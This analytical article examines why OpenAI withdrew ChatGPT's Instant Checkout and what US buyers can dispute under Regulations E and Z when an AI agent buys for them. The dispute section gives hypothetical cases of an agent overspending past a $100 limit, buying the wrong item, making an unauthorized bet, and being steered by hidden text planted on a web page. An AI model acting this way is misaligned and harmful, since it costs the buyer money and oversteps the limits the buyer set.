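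The article gives no failure rate or example of a failed Instant Checkout payment, but it names Akurateco, a company that sells payment orchestration, six times. Its diagnosis also doesn't fit the feature very well, because shoppers confirmed each order themselves. Cross-border payments, one of the article's main concerns, hardly mattered in a service for American shoppers. The article also acknowledges that early users were unimpressed because the feature was not meaningfully better than Amazon, which would have kept people away even if every payment had gone through.

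Better evidence about failing orders comes from QAwerk, a software-testing company whose founder, Konstantin Klyagin, answered Jarboe's questions for a September 2026 article. QAwerk has tested more than 300 client projects, but these were not tests of Instant Checkout. In one of them, a sales site called Pridefit, engineers found that two parts of the system kept copies of the same subscription plans that differed slightly in price and other details. A person might refresh the page or never notice, but an agent that picks a plan from one copy may get stuck when the checkout compares it with the other. QAwerk fixed the problem by making every part of the site use a single source.

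Klyagin expects mismatches between systems to cause more trouble than agents choosing the wrong product. In one of his examples, a request times out and the agent sends it again. If the merchant's system doesn't recognize the repeat, it could create a second order. In another, the merchant completes a refund before the updated order status reaches the agent. He recommends that merchants test their checkouts with many rapid requests at once, check that their product data match wherever a machine might read them, and make sure refunds go through correctly the first time.

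Jarboe presents this testing as showing that checkouts, product data and refunds aren't ready for agents. But when asked for a real case, Klyagin said he had not seen a verified incident in which an agent caused a client's checkout to fail. The Pridefit mismatch was an ordinary software fault that an agent would handle worse than a person. QAwerk's testing therefore makes the infrastructure explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that such faults lost Instant Checkout any sales.

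QAwerk sells testing, PSE Consulting sells advice on payments, and Adyen sells the shared layer that its posts recommend. In June 2026, according to The Paypers, Adyen launched Adyen Agentic, which lets large merchants connect once and sell through several AI services. Adyen's offering closely matches its diagnosis, with a product feed that adapts to each AI service and a cart with live prices, tax and shipping.

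None of this makes the diagnosis wrong. These companies work with merchants' systems every day, and Adyen would have little reason to build a product for a problem its customers didn't have. But they learn much more about merchants who struggle to connect and orders that go wrong than about shoppers who ignore a "Buy" button. Their admissions are therefore better evidence than their diagnoses. Katyal, like Klyagin, made such an admission when he ended his post on onboarding by saying that agentic commerce "still has a product market fit question to answer", meaning nobody has yet shown that enough people want it.

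### Walmart and Etsy as tests

If unready merchants were the main obstacle, a merchant with excellent systems should have done well. In *ChatGPT just became a shopping channel*, Simon (2025) judged Walmart ready for this kind of selling and most other retailers unready. Yet Walmart's conversion rate inside ChatGPT was only about a third of the rate on its website.

Defenders of the infrastructure explanation can reasonably reply that even if Walmart's systems were ready, the checkout had no shared cart and no link to the shopper's Walmart account, and these are infrastructure too. Retailers had noticed such gaps before the poor results came in. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature would need live stock tracking, coupons, promotions, links to the retailer's loyalty program and store pickup before it was "ready for prime time". The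 executive also wanted it to collect customer data, which would have benefited the retailer more than the shopper.

The infrastructure explanation fits Etsy less well. The lack of a shopping cart should have mattered less there, Etsy already handled tax, and it had been part of Instant Checkout from the first day, so onboarding was not the problem. Its sales were low even though most of the problems usually blamed were absent. Out-of-date listings or declined payments could still have been the cause.

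EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s agentic commerce ambitions get a reality check* reached the opposite conclusion from Jones. It accepted that the technical problems were significant but thought them solvable, and inferred that OpenAI was more likely responding to weak adoption by retailers and shoppers. Adyen also considers all five constraints solvable, but the inference is weak because companies often abandon solvable problems when the solution costs too much or takes too long. How much OpenAI was willing to spend would have depended partly on how many sales it expected, so low demand could have made the technical problems decisive.

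### What would count against the explanation

The reply about carts and loyalty accounts can make the infrastructure explanation impossible to disprove with sales figures. Every unsuccessful checkout lacks something, so anyone who counts each missing feature as infrastructure can explain every poor result the same way. If Walmart's shoppers had had a shared cart and still not bought, a defender could have blamed the lack of coupons, and if coupons had been added, the lack of store pickup.

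A narrower definition avoids this by counting an infrastructure failure only when a shopper tries to place an order and the systems can't complete it correctly. This makes the explanation testable. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see a "Buy" button. In one case, 40 press it and confirm their details, but 30 of them run into a missing size, a changed total or a declined payment, and 10 orders go through. In another, only 12 press it, and 10 orders go through. The conversion rate is 1% in both cases, but only the first would strongly support the infrastructure explanation. In the second, most shoppers turned away before the merchant's checkout could fail, so the cause would have to be something they could see or already believed, such as the one-item limit or a distrust of paying in a chat.

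OpenAI could count both the shoppers who started checkout and those who completed an order, since ChatGPT opened the checkout sessions and was notified of each completed order. It did not give these figures when it explained the withdrawal. The figures would still leave out shoppers who saw a wrong delivery date or shipping cost in the chat and never started checkout.

Under the narrow definition, infrastructure also excludes shoppers' trust, which better software may not create. Forkast made this objection to Adyen's new product, citing an April 2026 survey in which 42% of American online shoppers said they would not trust AI with purchases above $25. Those answers might change if a checkout worked reliably for a year or two. But if distrust remained after orders were going through reliably, Jones could no longer attribute the friction to infrastructure.

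Google may provide the most useful test of this explanation. Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, which sells tools for online visibility, thinks that keeping tens of millions of listings accurate and consistent takes about a decade to get right, and that Google has already done it with its Merchant Center, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. According to Forrester, Google also added a shopping cart for agents, access to merchants' catalogs and linked loyalty accounts to UCP on 19 March 2026. Eleven days later, Jones's article listed shoppers' identity among the problems that would take years to solve. He may still be right, since these features are of no use until merchants adopt them. Once enough merchants do, Google's shoppers will have the cart, the membership and the current stock levels that Instant Checkout lacked. If they still prefer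 to click through and pay on the merchant's site, it will be difficult to keep blaming infrastructure for Instant Checkout's withdrawal.

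## The control explanation: AI finds the product, the merchant makes the sale

According to the control explanation, merchants wanted to make the sale themselves, and OpenAI gave way because it needed their products. Modern Retail put this most directly, writing that retailers "simply aren't ready to hand off the checkout experience to an AI agent" and had decided with OpenAI to leave discovery to ChatGPT and keep the rest of the transaction.

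Modern Retail cited several people who had worked on Instant Checkout, but they also said the feature hadn't driven sales. Merchants would go back to their own websites if they valued running the checkout themselves, but also if they had sold very little in the chat. The control explanation therefore needs evidence that merchants would have wanted the checkout back even if sales had been respectable.

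### One description, several causes

Marketing agencies also concluded that AI was becoming a place to find products while merchants kept control of the sale. Sentient AEO, which writes about how brands can appear in AI answers, cited Walmart, Shopify and Etsy and summarized the pattern as "Discovery in AI. Conversion on your own terms." MarTech reached a similar conclusion from Walmart's results.

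This fairly describes what happened after March 2026, but people who accept it disagree about the cause. Sentient AEO itself called the failure a conversion problem, which is closer to the demand explanation. Winsome Marketing blamed trust and habit, since people have spent years buying from Amazon, brands' websites and familiar apps. Clear Ads' *OpenAI Just Quit Native Checkout. Here's What Actually Happened* blamed product data, which Google had spent 20 years organizing while OpenAI tried to skip the work. Josef (2026), in *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift*, written for the payments company Checkout.com, said that shoppers already research in one place and buy in another, and that one universal checkout can't easily handle every merchant's stock, promotions and customer accounts. Any of these reasons could have separated product discovery from checkout even if no merchant had cared about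 control.

Agencies were also interested in discovery before Instant Checkout failed. At launch, Digiday's *‘It’s like Google all over again’* quoted Martin Kristiseter, who runs the marketing company Digital Remedy. He compared the feature to search engine optimization and wondered how brands could make sure they showed up. Agencies sell that kind of help, so they would probably have told merchants to focus on discovery even if Instant Checkout had succeeded.

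In June, Fortune (2026) published an account that reverses cause and effect. It reported the views of Melissa Bridgeford, whose company Wizard Commerce makes AI shopping agents, and said that OpenAI's decision to drop the feature led Walmart and other early retailers to pull out. The dates make this doubtful for Walmart, whose Sparky app reached ChatGPT only 20 days after the withdrawal became public. That is very little time to build and test linked accounts and carts. Walmart had probably started before the announcement, though it may have done so because OpenAI warned it privately.

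### Making the sale without running the checkout

Under Instant Checkout, the seller was always the merchant of record, but it did not control what the shopper saw between choosing a product and paying for it, because ChatGPT stayed "at the center of every step", as Search Engine Land put it at launch.

Josef draws the same distinction. He writes that the withdrawal changed "who now controls the checkout, not where the checkout happens". The claim about location is too strong, since in one of the two new arrangements he describes, the shopper leaves ChatGPT and pays on the merchant's website or app.

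Merchants can make more money when they control the checkout. If a shopper asked ChatGPT for running shoes and pressed "Buy", the shoe store would receive an order for one pair, an address and a payment token. On its own website, the store could also suggest socks. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that retailers want the chance to show shoppers their other products. He said a retailer that lets someone else control its customer base becomes "a commodity-based business" that just refills orders.

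Such suggestions may lead people to spend more. Walmart's US chief executive, David Guggina, says that people who use Sparky spend about 35% more than other shoppers, according to EMARKETER's *The future of agentic commerce hinges on the customer experience*. But people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant, so Sparky may be responsible for only part of the difference.

The store's website can also apply a coupon, add loyalty points and recognize a returning customer. The retail executive who spoke to Modern Retail in October 2025 said Instant Checkout still lacked features like these. OpenAI could have supplied everything the executive listed and still run the checkout, so the requests don't prove that retailers wanted control. The executive was describing a version of Instant Checkout that a large retailer might accept, which counts somewhat against the idea that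 retailers objected to OpenAI running the checkout at all.

Etsy gave the clearest account of what customer data merchants were missing. According to Mishra, its spokesperson said that Etsy mainly got data from after a completed purchase through Instant Checkout, while an app could provide data from earlier in the shopper's search. With Instant Checkout, the shoe store would learn that someone had bought a size 10, but not that they had first looked at a more expensive pair and disliked the color.

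Large retailers also earn money from retail media, the advertising they sell on their own websites and apps. EMARKETER wrote that retailers had worried from the beginning that agentic commerce would reduce this income and weaken customers' loyalty. The grocery delivery company Instacart has more than $1 billion in revenue from advertising and other sources, and now wants to sell ads inside conversations with its own shopping assistant, which already leads to bigger orders, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026). Small stores usually have no advertising business to protect, so this motive applies much more to companies like Walmart and Instacart than to most of Shopify's merchants.

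### Lipsman and Seufert's prediction

Two analysts had predicted that merchants would resist. On 6 October 2025, a week after the launch, the retail analyst Andrew Lipsman published a critique of agentic commerce, which PPC Land summarized. Lipsman quoted Eric Seufert, who writes the industry publication MobileDevMemo and argued that retailers want to control the customer relationship and make money from customer data through advertising, and that agentic commerce conflicts with both aims. Seufert expected retailers to admit outside agents only through "narrowly-scoped, explicit partnerships" on terms that favored them.

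There was already some evidence for this. In August 2025, Amazon updated the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may read so that it barred AI crawlers from OpenAI, Google and others. Shopify was less strict and asked that agents include a human review step and use its checkout technology. In February 2026, eBay banned unauthorized "buy-for-me" bots, according to Webinterpret's *OpenAI’s reversal on Instant Checkout and the future of agentic commerce*.

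These bans show that marketplaces object to agents that use their sites without permission. The bans are weaker evidence about Instant Checkout, because merchants had to join it before ChatGPT could sell their products.

Seufert's prediction fits the ChatGPT apps well, since each is a specific partnership in which the retailer sets many of the terms. It is less consistent with what else retailers did. He thought they had no commercial reason to let outside agents browse their catalogs freely, yet Target, Best Buy, Sephora and others sent ChatGPT the product data it needed to help shoppers find products, even though retailers sell much of their advertising at that stage.

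Lipsman agreed that retailers had little reason to let OpenAI come between them and their customers, but he also expected shoppers to resist. He listed eight conditions for a successful purchase by an agent and guessed the probability of each. For example, he gave a 50% chance that the shopper would trust the agent with financial information and a 25% chance that they would accept a product without inspecting it. If the conditions are independent, multiplying the eight probabilities gives about one successful purchase in 680 attempts.

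None of those eight conditions concerns merchants. Lipsman also noted that shoppers had repeatedly rejected "Buy" buttons on social media because they preferred to deal with retailers directly. He was right that Instant Checkout would struggle, but he gave so many reasons that its failure doesn't show which was correct. He also specializes in retail media, so he was defending his own industry.

The analyst Karsten Weide thought that blocking shopping bots would be "a losing defensive battle", because small, specialized retailers would gain an advantage by admitting them and others would eventually have to follow. This is a serious objection to the control explanation. Every retailer might prefer that nobody sell inside ChatGPT, but once a competitor does, the others risk losing customers. OpenAI added to this pressure by considering whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout when several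 sold the same product. But so few merchants ever went live that this pressure had little chance to build.

### What merchants built instead

Walmart took back the most control, since its ChatGPT app uses Walmart's own accounts, cart and payment system. Paid ChatGPT subscribers received the app first, and Walmart was also discussing a version for Anthropic's Claude, according to Albu. Morris reported in *The Reason Walmart's ChatGPT Experience Flopped* that buyers would not have to visit Walmart's website, and that Walmart regarded Sparky as a way to control the customer experience.

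According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Walmart's Daniel Danker has described agentic commerce as two AI agents working together. In this arrangement, OpenAI's agent finds the customer and Walmart's agent makes the sale.

Sparky gave Walmart control and removed the one-item limit, so Walmart would have had good reason to build it even if it had wanted only a multi-item cart. Sparky's sales could still help test the demand explanation. If people readily buy through Sparky without leaving ChatGPT, dislike of paying inside a chatbot can't have been the main reason they ignored Instant Checkout. But good sales would not show whether the cart or Walmart's control was responsible. EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky* said Walmart still faced the challenge of making sure Sparky performed well.

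Etsy's plans were less definite. It told Modern Retail that an app would give it more control over the shopping experience than OpenAI's template had, and that it hoped to use the app to highlight its sellers and their original work. Mishra reported that Etsy also told CNBC it had not settled on a timeline and might not use an app in the long term. This uncertainty makes it less clear that Etsy left Instant Checkout to regain control.

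Instacart, Lowe's and Expedia let ChatGPT help customers choose products, but they take the payment themselves. Instacart said its own checkout could handle substitutions, current prices and other complications of a grocery basket. Only a very small share of its orders began with AI agents. Expedia emphasized the help it gives travelers when something goes wrong with a booking. Chandhu Nair, who oversees AI at Lowe's, told Modern Retail that he wanted the brand to appear wherever customers were starting to search, and wasn't looking for an immediate increase in sales.

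Reports differ on whether Instacart's ChatGPT app allowed direct checkout. On 12 March, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) described Instacart as the only company whose ChatGPT app did. Two weeks later, Modern Retail, which spoke to Instacart, wrote that the app linked to Instacart's website for payment. Instacart may have changed the app in the meantime, or one of the reports may be wrong.

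The timing of these apps is some of the best evidence for the control explanation. DoorDash, Instacart and Target had announced or launched theirs by the end of 2025, before Walmart and Etsy disclosed weak sales, so they were not reacting to those results. DoorDash later said that the end of Instant Checkout fit its aim of using ChatGPT for discovery while bringing customers the existing DoorDash experience. But grocery orders contain many items and Instant Checkout could sell only one, so a grocer that didn't care about control would also have chosen an app.

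Shopifreaks notes that the new model made retailers do more of the development work, which suggests that those who built apps valued what they gained. The approach kept spreading. In August 2026, Albertsons introduced a plugin that lets customers shop at its Safeway supermarkets through ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Lets Safeway Customers Shop Using ChatGPT* (2026).

### Would merchants have given up control for more sales?

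Merchants' own statements can't show how much control mattered, because other retailers, like Expedia, have a business to defend. Etsy's statement that it wanted more control and earlier access to shoppers' data is more credible, because it admits self-interest and Etsy had little to gain from exaggerating. Walmart told Morris that the low conversion rate hadn't bothered it. If that's true, something other than sales must have driven its decision, but companies often play down disappointing results.

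Higher sales could outweigh the loss of control, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a retailer makes $10 on a $40 order and earns another $3 from extra purchases and advertising when it runs the checkout. In the chat, it loses the $3 and pays OpenAI 4%, or $1.60, which leaves $8.40. If ChatGPT shows the product to 1,000 people and a link to the retailer's website brings 30 orders, the retailer makes $390. A "Buy" button in the chat would have to bring 47 orders from the same 1,000 people to do better. A retailer that cared only about profit would therefore give up control if the button brought about 55% more orders than the link.

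Walmart reported a difference in the other direction. If the button brought only 10 orders, the retailer would make $84, $306 less than from the link. The 20 missing orders would account for $260 of that shortfall, the missing extras on the other 10 for $30, and OpenAI's fee for $16. In this example, the retailer would go back to its own checkout mostly because the button sold too little, even though control was worth something.

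The calculation leaves out a long-term risk. A customer who gets used to buying in ChatGPT may stop visiting the retailer's website, and OpenAI could then raise its fee. This risk grows with in-chat sales, so a successful Instant Checkout might have attracted small merchants while making large ones more determined to negotiate.

Retailers' actions suggest that many would trade away some control. Walmart accepted Instant Checkout in October 2025, when it could hope for good sales. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it agreed to let people buy its products directly in Google's chatbot Gemini, although by March it was planning to put Sparky there too. On the day OpenAI explained its change of direction, Gap said that shoppers would be able to buy its clothes inside Gemini, according to Axios. Meta launched its own checkout the same week, according to Retail TouchPoints' *AI Shopping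 Update* (2026).

The fee may have made a difference. Google charged merchants no additional fee for sales in Gemini at the time, according to The Keyword, while OpenAI had charged Shopify's merchants 4%. But Gap's decision is hard to explain if retailers refused on principle to sell inside another company's chatbot.

The Retail Media Breakfast Club podcast episode *OpenAI Killed Instant Checkout… But Agentic Shopping Isn’t Dead* argues that shopping through an AI assistant works at the Chinese company Alibaba, which owns the assistant, the marketplace, the payment system and the logistics. This supports the control explanation, because Alibaba doesn't have to persuade another retailer to give up its checkout. But Alibaba also avoids most of the infrastructure problems of connecting separate companies, so its success supports the infrastructure explanation just as well.

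According to the same episode, AI threatens the $60 billion retail media industry even when the retailer keeps the checkout. Advertisers pay to reach people while they are searching for products, and those searches are moving into chatbots. Walmart and Instacart can recover extra sales and loyalty accounts by taking the payment themselves, but they can't show an ad to someone who has already chosen a product in ChatGPT. If advertising income had mattered most to them, they would have had reason to keep their catalogs out of ChatGPT too.

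### OpenAI's own commercial motives

OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to leave checkout to merchants. Search Engine Land suggested that advertising on product discovery could become more important to OpenAI if purchases took place elsewhere. Keeping merchants and their product data in ChatGPT would then have mattered more than a fee on a small number of sales.

American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments* quotes the consultant Aaron McPherson, who thinks AI companies don't need to build connections to merchants because agents will soon be able to use websites designed for people. On this view, OpenAI stopped investing in a technology it would not need. Merchants would keep their checkouts but lose some of the benefits, because an agent sent to buy shoes has no reason to look at socks as well. Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Extends WebMCP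 Into Checkout For Browser Agents* that Shopify moved in this direction in September, when it opened its checkout to browser agents.

Forrester suggested that OpenAI might be outsourcing checkout to Amazon and to brands' apps, and that Instant Checkout could return as an Amazon "Buy" button. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout on 4 March. A week later, Amazon began accepting product feeds from merchants for Shop Direct, a service that shows Amazon's customers products it doesn't sell and links to the merchants' websites.

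Amazon had a reason to want such a partnership. In Forrester's February survey, 71% of online American adults had searched for products on Google in the past month, and 54% had done so on Amazon. A few years earlier, Amazon had been the more common starting point. OpenAI had a reason too. At a 4% fee, it would have needed $1.25 trillion in sales through Instant Checkout to collect $50 billion, the amount of Amazon's investment. An investment isn't income, but the comparison shows that the checkout was worth far less to OpenAI than its relationship with Amazon.

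Forrester offered no evidence beyond this motive and the dates. It cited no contract term, statement or person involved linking the investment to the checkout, and acknowledged that it was imagining what might follow. In a later post on consumers and answer engines, Forrester wrote more confidently that OpenAI had chosen to outsource checkout and partnered with Amazon instead, but it still didn't show that one decision led to the other.

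Other events fit the theory poorly. Merchants were already waiting to join Instant Checkout before the partnership became public, so its troubles had begun earlier. In February, OpenAI was still preparing new storage for card details, which would have been odd if it had already decided to give the checkout to Amazon. In March, it directed purchases to merchants' own websites and apps and welcomed Sparky, the assistant of Amazon's largest American competitor. When OpenAI returned to payments in November, it launched its own wallet (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

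## What US buyers can dispute when an agent makes the purchase

In the months after OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, some people in the payments industry warned that companies were developing agent payments faster than ways to settle the resulting disputes. If they were right, agentic commerce faced a further obstacle, because shoppers who can't get refunds for an agent's mistakes and merchants who may have to pay for those mistakes both have good reason to avoid agent purchases.

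### Chargebacks911's warning

After Visa expanded its program for agent payments in late April 2026, Chargebacks911, a US company that manages payment disputes, warned that existing dispute procedures assume a person decided to buy, according to The Paypers. Under that assumption, a bank can settle a dispute by asking what the cardholder chose. When an agent makes the purchase, the bank may have no such choice to examine. Donald Kossmann, the company's chief technology officer, shares Sheinfeld's concern that fraud systems built for human shoppers misjudge agents.

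In *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?*, Chargebacks911's chief executive, Monica Eaton, describes a customer who doesn't want an item even though the card wasn't stolen, the merchant made no mistake and the agent followed its instructions. Eaton expects such customers to go straight to a dispute, which typically costs a British online merchant £15 to £40 to handle. The company told TechRound that many may not notice the purchase until they read their statements weeks later.

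Chargebacks911 sells a system that records what an agent had permission to do and when it acted, which is the evidence it says merchants will need. These outlets also reported its warning without any count of disputes over agents' purchases. Others had already asked what happens after the sale when Eaton told TechRound that nobody was asking loudly enough. In October 2025, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered in *The Next AI Frontier* what would happen if an agent booked the wrong hotel. That fall, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, held a two-day symposium on the subject, with Mastercard, Google, Stripe and federal regulators among the participants. It published the results as *Agentic AI Payments* (2026).

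*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), written by researchers outside the dispute business, makes a stronger version of the claim. In its example, a person tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, but the agent makes an unauthorized bet and loses the money, and nobody has to pay it back. A shopper who pays by card in the United States has legal rights against the bank, though the paper's claim may be true of a bad currency trade. Two federal regulations determine the extent of those rights.

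### What counts as an unauthorized payment

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both, with official comments on how to apply them.

Under Regulation E, as the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* sets out, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
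2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

Regulation Z has a similar definition but a broader idea of authority. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats a charge as unauthorized only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law usually determines whether such authority existed. Davis Wright Tremaine illustrates express authority with an instruction to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each, and implied authority with a standing request for the regular Sunday groceries, which leaves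 the agent some discretion. If the cardholder's conduct gives a merchant good reason to think the agent is allowed to buy, the agent may have apparent authority even if the cardholder privately told it not to buy.

A buyer usually loses little when a payment is unauthorized. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* caps the loss from a lost or stolen debit card at $50 if the buyer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing. After that the cap rises to $500. If the buyer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, the buyer's liability for later transfers can be unlimited. The cap for credit cards is $50, with no two-day deadline.

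Carelessness does not raise the limits on a buyer's liability for unauthorized debit card payments. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even a person who writes the PIN on the card keeps the same protection. The Consumer Bankers Association says the bank or card issuer must prove that the buyer authorized the payment.

Buyers can also report other errors. For debit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives them 60 days from the statement to do so. The bank has 10 business days to decide, or up to 90 days for a debit card purchase if it credits the buyer the disputed money in the meantime. For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* also allows 60 days but requires written notice. The buyer can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to two billing cycles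 but no more than 90 days.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

The main difficulty for buyers is an official comment on Regulation E, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. If a consumer gives a card to someone, "such as a family member or co-worker", who then goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's permission had ended. For example, if someone lends a debit card to a cousin for $100 of groceries and the cousin spends $200, the bank owes the cardholder nothing. Regulation Z has almost the same comment for credit cards.

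An AI agent that overspends is much like the cousin, but Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. This might suggest that the comment doesn't apply to agents and that the buyer gets the money back.

A bank can argue in two ways that the buyer must pay for an agent's purchase. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment using a tool, like a web browser. The bank can also argue that the company running the agent is a person, since the regulation counts corporations as persons, and that a buyer who stored a card with that company gave it the access device.

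To win, the buyer would have to persuade a court that someone else initiated the payment and that the exclusion for people trusted with the card doesn't apply. This might be possible if the buyer never gave the company a card or any other way to access the account. The buyer could also argue that the comment was written for relatives and colleagues, whose reliability a consumer can judge, and shouldn't extend to software whose mistakes nobody can predict.

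Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* calls the allocation of losses between buyers and banks "largely settled". Goodwin argues that someone who gives payment credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the resulting transactions unless they had told the bank that the third party no longer had permission, or the bank had breached its own security procedures. Goodwin concedes that this position is somewhat weaker for credit cards, where apparent authority "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its limits.

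The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. In its white paper, it accepts that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, but asks whether someone who lets an agent use a bank account has "provided" an access device. For credit cards, it calls it "at best, unclear" whether permission given to an agent counts as authority. Participants in its symposium also debated whether ordinary agency law, which governs people who act for others, applies to software. The association's doubts carry some weight because its members would save money if Goodwin were right. However, they are not independent of Davis Wright Tremaine's, because Goldberg and Lynham (2026) of that firm worked on the white paper.

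Goodwin probably has the better reading of Regulation E, because the most natural ways to apply its definition of an unauthorized transfer to an agent all leave the buyer liable. But it is too strong to call the question "settled." Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI. A year later, Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* reported that regulators had not applied the authority tests to agents either. Chargeflow sells chargeback services, but it had little reason to invent this.

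### One $200 order, five problems

If a buyer lets an agent shop with a stored card and a $200 charge appears, the buyer's rights depend on what went wrong and which card the agent used. The table covers only the two federal regulations.

| What went wrong | Debit card | Credit card | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent | Protected | Protected | The thief had no authority under either regulation |
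| The agent ignored a $100 limit | Unsettled, probably unprotected | Unsettled | The comments on a person who exceeds the authority given |
| The agent bought the wrong item within its limit | Unsettled, probably unprotected | Unsettled | The same comments; for credit cards, also whether the seller delivered "as agreed" |
| The agent bought the right item and the buyer regretted it | Unprotected | Unprotected | The buyer gave authority and the seller delivered as agreed |
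| The item was defective | Unprotected | Protected, with conditions | Regulation Z's rule on claims against the seller; Regulation E has no equivalent |

If a thief breaks into the buyer's account and has the agent send $200 headphones to another address, the charge is unauthorized, because the buyer gave the card to the agent's provider and not to the thief. If the buyer used a credit card, the loss can't exceed $50 and is usually zero, because Regulation Z imposes no liability when someone without authority orders over the internet with only the card's details.

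If the buyer used a debit card and the bank treats the break-in as the theft of an access device, the amount the buyer owes depends on how soon they report it. A buyer who learns of the theft on Monday and calls the bank by Wednesday owes at most $50. A buyer who waits until Friday could owe the whole $200 if the thief placed the order on Thursday and the bank shows that an earlier call would have prevented it. If the thief made the payment without an access device, the buyer owes nothing as long as they report it within 60 days of the statement. The CFPB gives an example of this with a $200 charge.

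The case is harder if the thief never logs in but plants hidden text on a web page that tricks the agent into buying something. The agent still had the buyer's permission to use the card, and the thief never obtained the card. The Consumer Bankers Association asks who would pay when someone compromises an agent, and the regulations don't make this clear.

**Overspending.** The buyer told the agent to spend no more than $100, and it bought headphones for $200. If the comment on Regulation E applies, the bank owes the buyer nothing, even for the $100 above the limit. The comment poses the same problem for a buyer who paid by credit card, and the merchant may also have had good reason to think the agent was allowed to spend the money. Even a buyer who shows that the agent lacked authority may have to give up the headphones, because neither regulation treats a payment as unauthorized if the buyer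 benefited from it.

A payment token capped at $100 would block the $200 charge, but only if the software turns the buyer's instruction into the right limit on the token.

Better records would help less than Chargebacks911 implies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, creates one signed record of what the user asked for and another of what the agent bought. With both, the buyer could prove that the agent broke a $100 limit. But under the comments on exceeded authority, the cardholder would still have to pay, not the bank, because the records would show that the agent had permission to use the card and misused it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, similarly argues that the protocol doesn't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve.

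**The wrong item.** Suppose the limit was $250 and the agent bought a $200 speaker when the buyer had asked for headphones. A token that restricts only the merchant and the amount would allow this. With a debit card, the buyer could say that the agent had authority to pay only for headphones, but the comment on people who exceed their instructions is relevant here too. The other errors listed in Regulation E don't help much. One is an "incorrect" transfer, but a bank investigating a card purchase checks, for example, whether the amount matches the receipt, and here it does.

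A credit card gives the buyer another argument. Under Regulation Z, a billing error includes delivery of something "different from that agreed upon". The buyer would win easily if the agent had ordered headphones and the store had sent a speaker. But the agent ordered a speaker and the store sent one, so the outcome depends on whether the agent's order bound the buyer. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed it. This favors the store. The buyer could still reply that the Act doesn't let software make contracts its user never wanted. The same dispute would arise over the association's example of an agent that orders 500 apples instead of five.

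In a harder example from Goodwin, the agent books a connecting flight that meets every requirement the traveler gave but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Because nobody can list every condition in advance, Goodwin expects much of the controversy to be over details the buyer and the provider never discussed.

**Regret.** The agent bought the headphones the buyer asked for, at an acceptable price, but the buyer no longer wants them. Neither regulation gives buyers a right to change their minds, with or without an agent. The buyer has to rely on the store's return policy, so it matters which store the agent chose. The agent may have accepted a final sale without telling the buyer.

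Goodwin warns merchants that buyers who regret a purchase will describe it as a delivery problem so that their claim fits Regulation Z. This may happen often, but Goodwin slightly overstates the danger when it writes that the card issuer must credit the buyer after a reasonable investigation. The regulation requires a credit only if the issuer finds that an error occurred. The issuer can reject the claim if its investigation shows that the store sent what the buyer's instructions called for.

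**If the headphones arrive defective**, with one side not working, a credit card buyer can refuse to pay the issuer on the same grounds they could use against the store, but only after trying in good faith to settle the matter with the store. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and, in most cases, have taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The buyer can withhold only what they still owe for the item, so someone who has paid $150 of the $200 can withhold $50.

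These rules on defects exclude debit cards, and Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include the quality of goods. A debit card buyer has to go to the store or use the card network's dispute rules. The same would be true if the buyer had ordered the headphones in person.

### Are dispute rights missing?

Buyers who use agents keep their protection against thieves and have the same rights over defective goods as anyone else who pays with the same card. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks also voluntarily waive the buyer's liability for unauthorized purchases and offer chargeback rights beyond what federal law requires. But the waiver doesn't help if the network treats an agent's mistake as an authorized purchase.

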